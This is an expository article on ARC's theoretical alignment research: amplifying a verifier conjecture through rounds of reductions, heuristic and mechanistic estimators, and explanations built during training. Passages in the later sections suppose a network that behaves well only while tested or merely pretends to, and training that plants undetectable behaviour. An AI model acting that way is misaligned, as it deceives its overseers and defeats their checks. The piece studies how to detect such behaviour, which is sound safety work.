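Let L be any NP problem whose members all lack P, and suppose that L contains at most 1% of the random circuits that lack P. The assumption is that there is a number δ between 0 and 1, the same for every such L, and a polynomial-time reduction f from L to the circuits without P, such that for a random circuit C

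Pr[f(C) is not in L | f(C) lacks P] ≥ δ.

Since f(C) lacks P exactly when C is in L, applying f to a random member of L gives a result outside L with probability at least δ.

Applying the assumption with L = V₀′ gives an f₀ that sends at least a fraction δ of V₀'s false positives to circuits that V₀ correctly rejects. V₁ therefore wrongly accepts at most 0.01(1 − δ) of the random circuits that lack P.

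We can now repeat the step with V₁ in place of V₀. Its false positives form another NP problem, V₁′, which is no larger than V₀′, so the assumption provides a reduction f₁ for it with the same δ. V₂ accepts C if V₁ accepts both C and f₁(C). After m rounds, the error is at most

0.01(1 − δ)ᵐ.

To reduce the error to one in a million, we need (1 − δ)ᵐ to be at most 1/10,000. If δ = 0.5, each round removes at least half of the remaining false positives, and 14 rounds bring the error down to about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If δ = 0.1, we need 88 rounds. Any positive δ works with enough rounds, so the proof needs a much weaker guarantee for a reduction's output than the 99% conjectured for random circuits.

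A complete verifier must accept every circuit that has P, so the share of random circuits it rejects is at most the share that lack P.

### What each round costs

V₂ runs V₁ twice, and V₁ runs V₀ twice, so the number of runs of V₀ doubles with every round. The prover has to supply an explanation for each run.

The circuits also get larger. The post's appendix assumes that every reduction takes time |C|^γ on an input of size |C|, with the same γ in every round, so its output can be as large as |C|^γ. Each later reduction runs on the previous one's output. Starting from a circuit C, V₀ may therefore have to read a circuit of size |C|^(γᵐ) after m rounds. If V₀ runs in time |C|^t, then Vₘ takes time up to about |C|^(t·γᵐ), and the explanations grow in a similar way.

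| δ | Rounds for an error of 10⁻⁶ | Runs of V₀ | γᵐ for γ = 1.1 | γᵐ for γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 16,384 | 3.8 | 16,384 |
| 0.1 | 88 | about 3 × 10²⁶ | about 4,400 | about 3 × 10²⁶ |

With γ = 2, each round could square the length of the circuit description. The first round could take it from 27.9 million bits to about 97 terabytes, and the second to about 6 × 10²⁹ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. After 14 rounds, the size of the largest circuit in bits would have about 122,000 digits.

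The theorem still holds, because |C|^16,384 counts as polynomial in complexity theory. For any fixed target error, m and the power of |C| are both fixed. But with γ = 2 and δ = 0.5, every halving of the error doubles the power, so an error of ε takes time of about |C|^(0.01t/ε), which is exponential in 1/ε. The error also can't shrink as circuits grow, because reaching an error of 1/n would require the power to grow with n, and the verifier would no longer run in polynomial time. The method therefore falls far short of the exponentially small error that Neyman suspects is possible.

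Even a constant γ is optimistic, as the post acknowledges in a footnote. As constructed above, f₀ writes the whole computation of V₀ into its output. If V₀ takes time |C|², then f₀(C) has size about |C|², and V₁, which runs V₀ on f₀(C), takes time |C|⁴. The next reduction, f₁, has to write out the computation of V₁, so f₁(C) has size |C|⁴ and V₂ takes time |C|¹⁶. The exponent squares each round, reaching 256 after three rounds and 65,536 after four. A constant γ would require reductions whose outputs are much smaller than the computations they describe.

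### How random the reductions' outputs need to be

The post raises the main doubt about the assumption. A false positive is a circuit that lacks P but has some structure that leads V₀ to accept it. A reduction might preserve this structure, or introduce similar structure, so that V₀ wrongly accepts the output every time. This could happen even if V₀ rejected at least 99% of the random circuits that lack P.

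This is a real danger for the f₀ constructed above, which produces circuits that leave u and y, two thirds of their wires, unchanged. ARC already expects the verifier to accept circuits that leave a third of their wires unchanged and have no other discernible structure. If V₀ accepts every circuit with that many unchanged wires, it accepts every output of f₀, so V₁ has the same false positives as V₀ and δ is zero. V₀ could also examine the remaining wires, but it would still have to accept f₀(C) for every C that isn't a false positive, including almost all random circuits, and somehow reject f₀(C) for many C that are false positives.

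The author replies that we can choose a less direct reduction. For example, we could translate the question of whether C is in V₀′ into a satisfiability problem, and then translate the formula into a reversible circuit. The author suggests that these extra steps would probably remove any structure that makes V₀ accept.

Research on satisfiability gives some reason to doubt this. The usual translation from a circuit to a formula gives each wire a variable and each gate a few clauses. An AND gate with inputs a and b and output c becomes three clauses:

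- c OR (NOT a) OR (NOT b)
- (NOT c) OR a
- (NOT c) OR b

Such patterns are easy to recognise. *High-Throughput SAT Sampling* (Ardakani, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recovers circuits from formulas of this kind. Its algorithm tests whether a variable is the output of a gate by working out from the clauses when the variable must be true and when it must be false. If the two conditions are exact opposites, it has found the gate. In one example, four clauses describe a switch that passes on one of two wires depending on a third. On 60 benchmark formulas, working with the recovered circuits on a graphics processor produced solutions between 33.6 and 523.6 times as fast as leading samplers. Nobody had tried to disguise these formulas, so the result shows only that an ordinary translation leaves much of a circuit's structure in place.

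Disguising the output may not help, because V₀ reads an explanation. Tzameret and Zhang (2023), in *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*, describe the same difficulty for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. An efficient algorithm may be unable to tell the string from a truly random one, but given the seed, it can run the generator and check that it produces the string. For this reason, the definitions they study require an adversary to certify that strings are *random*, which a seed can't do. V₀ has the easier task of accepting a circuit when an explanation reveals structure.

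From this we can derive an obstacle that the post doesn't discuss. We can modify any V₀ that satisfies the conjecture so that it also accepts a circuit X when the explanation is a program and its input that print X within |X|¹⁰ steps and are together at least 21 bits shorter than the description of X. Fewer than one random circuit in a million qualifies, because there are too few programs that short. The new verifier is still complete, and its error is still at most 1% unless V₀'s error was already very close to 1%.

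Consider an ordinary reduction f, whose output is much longer than its input. The program for f, together with C, is a short description of f(C), so the new verifier accepts f(C) for every large enough C. The reduction therefore removes no false positives, even if it scrambles its output thoroughly. A useful reduction would have to run for more than |f(C)|¹⁰ steps or produce a circuit whose description is barely longer than its input's.

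This doesn't refute Reduction-Regularity. The assumption lets us choose the reduction after the verifier, so we could look for a slower reduction. We could also start with a V₀ that doesn't have the extra rule, since the proof only needs the assumption to hold for one chain of verifiers. But the post assumes it for *every* suitable L, and reducing through satisfiability is not enough to make that stronger assumption true.

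### Reductions with random outputs

A reduction can also get around the extra rule by mixing in enough random bits that any description of its output listing them all would be as long as the output.

Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, show how difficult this is. They note that NP-completeness proofs typically rely on structures, called gadgets, that occur in only a negligible fraction of instances. Their own reduction has to produce nearly random graphs, so it can use only gadgets that random graphs are likely to contain anyway. It generates most of the graph at random and hides a tiling puzzle in it. It marks the puzzle's location with a group of about log n nodes in which every pair has a link in only one direction, and the directions put the nodes in order. Random graphs often contain such a group, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently.

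Certain edges in the graph encode the puzzle, and they look random only because the puzzle is random. The post's reductions start from false positives, which need not look random. Nobody has published a reduction of this kind for P.

Bogdanov and Trevisan describe the usual condition for a reduction to preserve guarantees about random instances. It must produce each output at most a polynomial factor more often than a random draw would. Suppose a reduction, applied to random false positives, produced no circuit more than 50 times as often as a random draw from the circuits that lack P. Since V₀ is wrong about at most 1% of those circuits, it would be wrong about at most 50% of the reduction's outputs, so δ would be 0.5.

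If later verifiers had equally good reductions, each round would cut the error by a larger proportion than the last, because the factor of 50 would multiply a smaller error. The error would fall from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.125%, 0.0078% and 0.00003%, so four rounds would bring it below one in a million. This assumes that each verifier's error is no higher on the larger circuits that the reductions produce. Bogdanov and Trevisan's condition allows a polynomial factor, which may be too large here. With a factor of 10,000, the first round would guarantee no improvement.

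A deterministic reduction that lengthens circuits can't come close to a factor of 50. It has far fewer possible inputs than there are circuits of the output length, so it produces a few of those circuits much too often and never produces the rest. The reduction therefore needs random bits, but the verifier doesn't have to draw new ones each time. For each circuit size, at least one fixed string of bits removes as many false positives as the average string does, and the verifier could store that string. Finding it may be infeasible, and a verifier with stored strings is slightly weaker than the single algorithm described in the conjecture.

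The previous section's transformation T would make *every* circuit without P look random, which would collapse the polynomial hierarchy. The reductions here only need to work well on a typical false positive, so that argument doesn't rule them out.

### Progress in only some rounds

The post also offers a weaker assumption. The error still tends to zero if infinitely many rounds, but not necessarily all, remove a fraction δ of the remaining false positives. The author considers this assumption even more plausible than the original.

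The weaker assumption helps only if the unproductive rounds remove at least a few false positives, so that the next round starts from a different set. Under Reduction-Regularity, a good reduction *exists* for a given set of false positives. If a round removes nothing, the set stays the same, so whether it has a good reduction doesn't change. Another round can help someone who picked a bad reduction when a good one existed, but not if all of them are bad.

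Unproductive rounds also multiply the power of |C| by γ, as productive ones do. If only one round in ten removes half of the false positives, reaching an error of one in a million could take 140 rounds, and with γ = 2 the power of |C| would be 2¹⁴⁰, or about 10⁴². The weaker assumption doesn't limit how many rounds may separate productive ones, so it gives no formula for the running time. But for any fixed error, the number of rounds is finite and the verifier still runs in polynomial time.

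The author suggests that experiments might support the assumption. Testing it directly would be hard because no verifier is known to satisfy the conjecture. But researchers could take a simple candidate verifier, such as one that looks for unchanged wires, generate some of its false positives, and measure how often various reductions turn them into circuits that the verifier rejects.

### Replies from ARC

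Hilton replied that the amplified conjecture, with resources exponential in 1/ε, seems plausible to him. An unconditional proof that the original conjecture implies the amplified one would therefore not make him much less confident in the original, though he would like to know how the resources must depend on ε. He also said that he didn't see why Reduction-Regularity should be true, but that he might need to think about it more.

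An earlier version of the argument requires much less computation but makes a stronger assumption, that the *original* verifier V₀ rejects at least a fraction δ of the reduction's outputs that lack P. V₂ can then accept C if V₁ accepts C and V₀ accepts f₁(C), and later rounds work the same way. Each round adds a single run of V₀, so 14 rounds take 15 runs instead of 16,384. No reduction has to work on another's output. If every reduction also takes time |C|^γ with the same γ, the total running time grows only in proportion to the number of rounds, and so to log(1/ε).

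Neyman pointed out that this would prove too much. By the earlier count of circuits, polynomially many rounds would remove every false positive, and that many rounds are feasible when the resources required grow with log(1/ε). If a single program could also generate all the reductions, the result would be an efficient verifier that is never wrong, and NP would equal coNP. The stronger assumption would therefore make ARC's conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman had not yet formed a view on Reduction-Regularity, but based on his intuition about the no-coincidence principle, he thought such an equivalence was unlikely to have an easy proof.

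In reply, the author agreed that it is "quite optimistic" to assume the same γ in every round. If the running time of the reductions grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds, the verifier's running time is again exponential in 1/ε, even under the stronger assumption. This happens in the standard construction, because each new reduction has to write out the latest verifier's computation, which V₀ then has to read. If V₀ takes time |C|², the exponent doubles every round and reaches 32,768 after 14 rounds. So the stronger assumption doesn't by itself imply NP = coNP. If the two classes differ and the conjecture is true, then either some round has no suitable reduction, or the reductions become slower without limit.

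The author calls Reduction-Regularity "quite reasonable" but is inclined to think that the original conjecture is false. These views are compatible, because anyone who accepts the assumption and doubts the amplified conjecture must also doubt the original. The post says that the amplified version should lower our confidence in the original, but that it is unclear by how much. The running-time analysis suggests that the drop should be small, because the amplified conjecture allows a verifier to take time |C|^16,384 or far longer to reach an error of one in a million, and so is only modestly stronger than the original.

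## Estimates that assume independence

The methods so far try to make a yes-or-no answer more reliable. ARC is now mostly trying to find an algorithm that instead takes a network and an explanation and estimates a number, such as the probability of a dangerous output. The estimate should be accurate, but nobody has to prove that it is. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls such an algorithm a *heuristic estimator*. The explanation it takes is a *heuristic explanation*, an argument that supports a best guess without proving it correct.

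### A guess that further arguments can change

The main ingredient is the *presumption of independence*. If we have estimates for two quantities X and Y, and know of no connection between them, we multiply:

𝔼[XY] ≈ 𝔼[X] · 𝔼[Y].

Here 𝔼 stands for the average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

Number theorists use this rule to estimate the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. But the two events are connected. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

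The same rule also predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 1, and it assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. The predicted probability accounted for chance but not for a connection that nobody had noticed yet.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, use a smaller example, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the 20 square roots from √101 to √120. A sensible estimate before calculating any digits is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Once the estimator has proofs for all 20 digits, it returns the true sum, 78.

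The first proof was correct, but it moved the estimate away from the truth. Someone could exploit this by proving to the estimator only the values of the nine digits that are 5 or more, which add up to 60. The estimator would then return 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, even though every argument it received was valid. A valid proof settles a statement regardless of what anyone adds later, but a heuristic estimate can depend on which true facts someone chose to present.

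Christiano, Hilton and their co-authors argue that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates were too high whenever some other known quantity was large, subtracting a correction would improve them. They try to make this precise by requiring the errors to be uncorrelated with a chosen set of predictors, but an estimator that meets even this requirement can be infeasible to compute. For products of normally distributed variables, they prove that computing a linear estimator of this kind is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

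ARC now usually calls these estimates *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of the word, but Winer's working rule is that a mechanistic estimate never assumes that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the rule with a network that takes n-bit inputs. A rough argument suggests that the average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs we try. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method with no other information returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred observed outputs as 1 and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the other outputs are 1 as well.

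### Multiplying probabilities inside one network

ARC wants to use such estimates in training. Suppose a program C labels each output of a network as catastrophic or not. The designers want to know how often a random input leads to a catastrophic output, so that they can train the network to produce fewer of them. If one input in 10¹⁸ does, sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one.

Now suppose that C labels an output catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

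10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

ARC estimates that measuring the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million runs. That is a bare minimum, since an event with probability one in a million has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs. With 100 million runs for each condition, the typical error in the product would be about 17%.

This is a direct-product step inside a single network. When we multiplied a verifier's error rates on three random circuits, the errors were independent because we drew the circuits separately. Here a single input x determines all three conditions. They would still be independent if each depended on a different group of random input bits, but a neural network mixes its inputs in every layer. Independence is now a claim about the network's structure, and it needs justification.

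Without independence, the three rates tell us only that the probability of a catastrophe is somewhere between 0 and 10⁻⁶. A small circuit shows how an overlap can spoil the product. In

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃),

each bracket is true for a quarter of all inputs, so multiplying gives 1/16. But both brackets use x₂. The circuit outputs TRUE exactly when all three bits are TRUE, which happens for 1/8 of inputs. An explanation that records the overlap is enough to correct the estimate.

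The error can be far larger when the probabilities are tiny. If one input in a billion triggers all three conditions through a shared cause, like the blind spot shared by ten checks, the true probability is about a billion times the estimate. Three million runs are very unlikely to include such an input.

### Pieces that cannot conspire

Winer describes the aim as breaking a large and frightening object into pieces that are both simple and independent of each other. Simplicity alone is not enough, because neurons might together produce behaviour that no single neuron is complicated enough to produce, such as behaving well only while people are testing the network. Winer says that many of ARC's algorithms build their estimates from terms that are uncorrelated as far as a careful observer can tell.

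Correlation affects how errors add up. If an estimate is the sum of 10,000 terms, each off by about 1 and independently as likely to be too high as too low, the total is off by about 100. If all the errors have the same sign, the total is off by about 10,000.

Winer's example is the *Liouville function* λ. For a whole number i, λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

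A sampling method computes λ for m random numbers and returns their average. A mechanistic method starts by presuming that λ is +1 half the time and that its values are unrelated, so its first estimate is 0. If it then computes λ for m numbers, it returns

(1/2³⁰) × (the sum of the m values),

which differs from the sampling estimate only in dividing by 2³⁰ instead of m. Each value it computes corrects that number's own contribution and nothing else. It may choose the m numbers at random, since the rule only forbids assuming that the remaining numbers are like them.

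If the values behaved like independent coin tosses, their sum would typically be about √(2³⁰), or 33,000, and their average about 0.00003, so the initial guess of 0 would be off by only that much. A sampling method would need around a billion samples to do as well, because its typical error with m samples is 1/√m.

Winer notes that mathematicians have proved the first presumption, that λ is +1 half the time, and that the independence assumption was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof checker Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof supplies a bound on the sum. For every ε > 0 there is a constant K such that, for all N,

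|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ K · N^(1/2 + ε).

Independent coin tosses would give a sum of about N^(1/2), so the values of λ cancel almost as well as coin tosses do, as the estimate of 0 requires for large N.

The values of λ are not independent. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i. For example, Winer mentions that λ(991,332,184) is −1, so λ(495,666,092) is +1. The bound also doesn't determine how often neighbouring numbers have the same value of λ, which is the subject of a separate conjecture by Chowla. The Riemann hypothesis therefore justifies this estimate, but not every estimate that treats the values as independent.

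Winer doesn't claim that every presumption of independence is right. Applying the no-coincidence principle to numbers, ARC believes that whenever a presumption fails, somebody could give an argument that explains the failure, and that the estimator could use this argument to correct itself.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges mechanistic estimators against sampling. Averaging a network's output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. For a yes-or-no output that is "yes" half the time, 10,000 samples (ε = 0.01) give a typical error of 0.005.

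The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do at least this well. Let M_θ be a network with parameters θ, a string of |θ| bits. It takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x. According to the principle, every architecture M has an estimator G such that for every θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant times |θ|, for which G meets three conditions at every ε > 0:

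- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of sampling: 𝔼_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

Without the third condition, G could simply sample. Since "mechanistic" has no formal definition, the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

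The contexts prevent π from simply containing the answer. In an earlier version, the network took only the input x and G had to estimate a single average, so π could state that average and G could copy it. With a 100-bit context there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many to write into π. An explanation that describes how the network works should help G estimate all of them.

ARC can't require G to be accurate in every context, because c could be a program that the network runs. G would then have to estimate the average output of any program, using an explanation written before anyone chose the program. Averaging over c lets G fail on a few difficult contexts. So this guarantee, like the 99% in ARC's earlier conjecture, allows exceptions that somebody could seek out.

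ARC explains why it believes the principle with an example circuit that takes 100 input bits. By a simple argument, the circuit should output 1 on 50% of inputs, but it does so on 49%, and the gap is too large to be luck. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect it. One possible reason for the gap is that gates share inputs, as in the small AND circuit, and π can record this. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. π then records that the other 90 bits have no effect, and G tries all 1,024 settings.

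If G has time for only 512 of the settings, it can count the rest as half 1s and half 0s. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples. ARC expects many cases like this, where part of the behaviour is effectively random and a mechanistic estimate is only modestly better than sampling. The general principle therefore requires only that the estimate match sampling. The hope is that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, including trained ones.

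Matching sampling is easy when catastrophes are rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a lock that opens on a single combination, where guessing that it never opens is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. If a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸, an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶. With 10,000 samples, the principle allows an average squared error of about 10⁻²². The estimate of 0 meets the requirement until ε² falls to about 10⁻¹⁸, which is when sampling would start to find catastrophes too. To tell 10⁻¹⁸ from 10⁻⁹, ARC needs an estimator that beats sampling by a wide margin, and the principle doesn't guarantee that one exists.

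Random networks are the best-understood case so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) has a theorem about simple layered networks that holds on average over random weights, as the layers get wider. Its method also beats sampling in practice. The method doesn't require an explanation of the network, because random weights have no learned structure to explain.

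### What it costs not to trust the explanation

In ARC's conjecture about reversible circuits, the verifier has to be reliable whatever explanation it is given. The matching sampling principle requires only that every network have a good explanation π, so G can return any number when given a bad one.

ARC considers what would happen if G accepted only claims it could check. Suppose a network's outputs behave like random coin tosses, with a fresh set for each θ. Most choices of θ give an average very close to 1/2, but someone could search for an unlucky θ whose average is 0.51. The explanation could include the true claim that this θ is unlucky, but that claim would have no short proof. If G could not use the claim, it would need enough time to be accurate for every θ, which ARC estimates would increase the running time by a factor of |θ|.

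We can derive this factor from *Hoeffding's inequality*, a version of the Chernoff bound. If we average m independent coin tosses, the probability that the result differs from 1/2 by more than t is at most 2e^(−2mt²). For one θ chosen in advance and t = 0.01, this bound is below 1% once m reaches about 26,500.

To cover every θ, we add up the failure probabilities of all 2^|θ| choices (a *union bound*) and require the total to be at most 1%:

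2^|θ| · 2e^(−2mt²) ≤ 0.01, so m ≥ (|θ| ln 2 + ln 200) / (2t²).

If θ has a million bits, m has to be about 3.5 billion. At that size the ln 200 term hardly matters, so m grows roughly in proportion to |θ|. Ordinary sampling reaches a typical error of 0.01 with 2,500 samples, so covering every θ takes about 1.4 million times as many samples, or about 1.4|θ| times.

In ARC's example, m is the number of different inputs the network can receive. If there are more than 3.5 billion, almost certainly every θ has an average within 0.01 of 1/2, and G can return 1/2 without running the network. If there are somewhat fewer, some θ may have an average further from 1/2. G then has to evaluate most of the inputs, because each output gives no information about the others.

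Sampling avoids this problem by drawing its inputs after θ is fixed. About 26,500 fresh samples are then enough for any θ. The same inputs would not be enough if the person choosing θ had seen them first. By the same calculation, a fixed test set that had to be representative for every possible million-bit network would need about 3.5 billion inputs. Adleman's argument for storing one string of coin tosses uses the same counting, with problem instances in place of parameter settings.

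For a network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, the bound is about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ evaluations. ARC doesn't expect anyone to have enough compute for the extra factor in practice, and prefers to let G rely on π without checking it. The guarantee then depends on where the explanation came from, so a user who receives π from a stranger has no protection. A sound verifier would protect them against any π.

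### Building the explanation during training

A principle which says only that π exists is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC's "train and explain" version adds a way to produce it. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters θ = T(s). The seed contains all the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π = E(s), and whose running time is at most a constant times that of T. The error condition becomes

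𝔼_(c,s)[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − 𝔼_x[M_T(s)(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · 𝔼_(c,s)[Var_x(M_T(s)(c, x))].

Because E has the seed, it can follow the training step by step and add to π whenever the network acquires new structure. If E takes as long as the training, it doubles the total computation, which ARC would consider a minor drawback compared with a catastrophe. E can also deal with the unlucky θ. If T tries many candidates and keeps the one with the most extreme average, E records this selection in π.

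The error is now an average over training runs as well as contexts, and a company usually deploys the network from one run. For yes-or-no outputs and ε = 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.000025. That limit allows one run in 10,000 to have an estimate off by 0.5 in every context, if the others are exact. Reducing ε makes such runs rarer, but the time needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². Training again with a new seed doesn't help, because it produces a different network.

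One proposal for what π should look like is a shorter program that quickly reproduces θ. ARC reasons that any structure which misleads an estimator should also make it possible to describe θ more briefly. The plan has two steps:

1. Find an estimator that needs no explanation and works for every θ that has no much shorter description of this kind.
2. For any other θ, let π be the shorter description. G checks that π really produces θ, then applies the first estimator to π.

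G can check this explanation, unlike a report that θ is unlucky. Winer describes the idea as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. It has the same purpose as a random self-reduction, but it removes the structure from an unusual network instead of hiding the network among random ones. The uncertain step is the first, which assumes that an estimator that works for random parameters also works for all parameters that can't be compressed quickly.

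Winer uses AlphaZero, a game-playing network trained without human games, to show how much the choice of description matters. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe the network completely. But producing the weights from that description means repeating the training. Winer suggests that an explanation might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

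The main reason for watching the training instead of studying the finished network is obfuscation, the rewriting of a program to hide how it works. According to Winer, most cryptographers believe that a strong form called *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If somebody scrambled a network in this way, its weights could be useless to an estimator given only the finished network.

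A record of the scrambling would still serve as an explanation, as it would for a scrambled reversible circuit. Someone who watched the scrambling could write that record down, but recovering it from the scrambled version alone could be infeasible. More generally, someone who controls training can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection of the finished network would detect.

Winer expects ordinary training to produce knowledge that nobody could feasibly extract afterwards, even without deliberate obfuscation. For example, a network might learn that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. Under ARC's plan, π gains such a fact whenever the network learns it. If the network later proposed using those chemicals, the estimate of the damage would take the ozone layer into account.

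This requires access to training from the start. Companies often build new models on a base model they trained earlier, and if nobody ran E during that earlier training, they might have to train the base model again. Even a complete record of training may not be an explanation, since it shows how every weight changed at each step but not why the changes improved the network's answers.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

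Research on *circuit discovery* gives some reason for doubt. A circuit is a small group of neurons that accounts for some of a network's behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show that deciding whether a simple layered network has a group of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a given input, when the other neurons are removed, is NP-complete, even if the network has only a few layers.

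The proof turns the problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a graph that are all linked to each other, into the problem of finding a working circuit of a given size in a network. The network has an input neuron, an output neuron, and one neuron for each point and each link in the graph. A link's neuron fires only if the neurons for both of its endpoints are present, and the output neuron fires only if enough link neurons do. For a clique of ten points, that threshold is 45, the number of links among ten points. A working circuit of 57 neurons (45 links, ten points, one input and one output) exists exactly when the graph has such a clique.

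The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on *every* input. It is then complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because even checking a proposed circuit means checking all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient algorithms for several kinds of approximate answer, under standard assumptions. Similar results hold for explanations about inputs. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) studies the problem of finding the smallest change to an input that alters a network's output. If P differs from NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a change within a factor of 2^p(n) of the smallest, for any polynomial p, where n is the size of the network.

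Less ambitious searches can be easy. We can remove neurons one at a time until the output for a given input changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit gives the original output and contains at least one neuron that is necessary for it, though it may also contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods find circuits of this kind, which would explain why the circuits often fail on new inputs.

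These theorems concern worst cases and the search for *small* circuits in trained networks. They don't rule out ARC's plan, because ARC's explanations may be as large as the network and E has access to the training process. But they make it unlikely that a general method could extract the best explanation from any set of weights. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

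Another objection is that some of what a network does has no explanation inside it. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training data. If an explanation can include that as a brute fact, it might also include "the model behaves well when we ask it to" as a brute fact, and then we could not use it to detect a model that was only pretending. But an algorithm that tries to explain everything could take unlimited time. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both, and the algorithm could waste time rediscovering Newton's theory.

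ARC's current answer is to separate the data from the network. Winer accepts learning about the data from samples because nature has not been optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have shaped the network to look good to its designers. Given what E learns about the data, the network's behaviour is purely mathematical, and ARC wants to explain all of it. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real-world data so far and doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice for an estimator.

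Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, makes the case for continuing in *Returning to ARC*. The plan rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. When the result of a calculation has surprised mathematicians or physicists, they have nearly always understood it eventually. One awkward case is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square tables of 1s and −1s with every pair of rows at right angles. Mathematicians widely expected it to be true, but researchers at ARC couldn't find a simple reason for it.

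The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Training finds much more complicated ones by *gradient descent*, which improves a network through many small adjustments to its weights, and Christiano hopes that the same kind of search could also find the explanations. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%. The historical record may also make the bet look better than it is, because mathematicians found phenomena that people could notice and describe, and a network may behave in ways that people can't.

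Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He argues that the goals are still worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

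In the discussion below the post, Christiano describes what a successful explanation of a chess program would do. It would let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. The explanation would not be readable or contain the word "trying". But if the program had stopped trying to win in certain positions, the estimate for those positions would fall, because a full account of why the program wins has to include whatever makes it try.

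ARC is far from this. Christiano says it can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that it is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training does. The bets are now specific enough to fail, so he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within six to twelve months whether they have failed.

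## Experiments on random and trained networks

An estimate of a whole network's behaviour combines many approximations, one for each layer or neuron, and each is slightly off. There is no general theorem for predicting whether these errors cancel or add up in a given network. But if a network is small enough to run billions of times, researchers can compare the estimate with the network's measured behaviour. ARC has mostly done this for networks with random weights and for a few very small trained ones.

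### Following a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each layer multiplies n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights and applies ReLU to the results. ARC draws the weights at random, with variance 2/n, then keeps them fixed. The inputs are n independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given the network's weights.

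ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, never runs the network on an input. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order ones are the averages. The second-order ones are the variances and the covariances, which measure how two quantities vary together. Cumulants of order three and above measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For two quantities X and Y,

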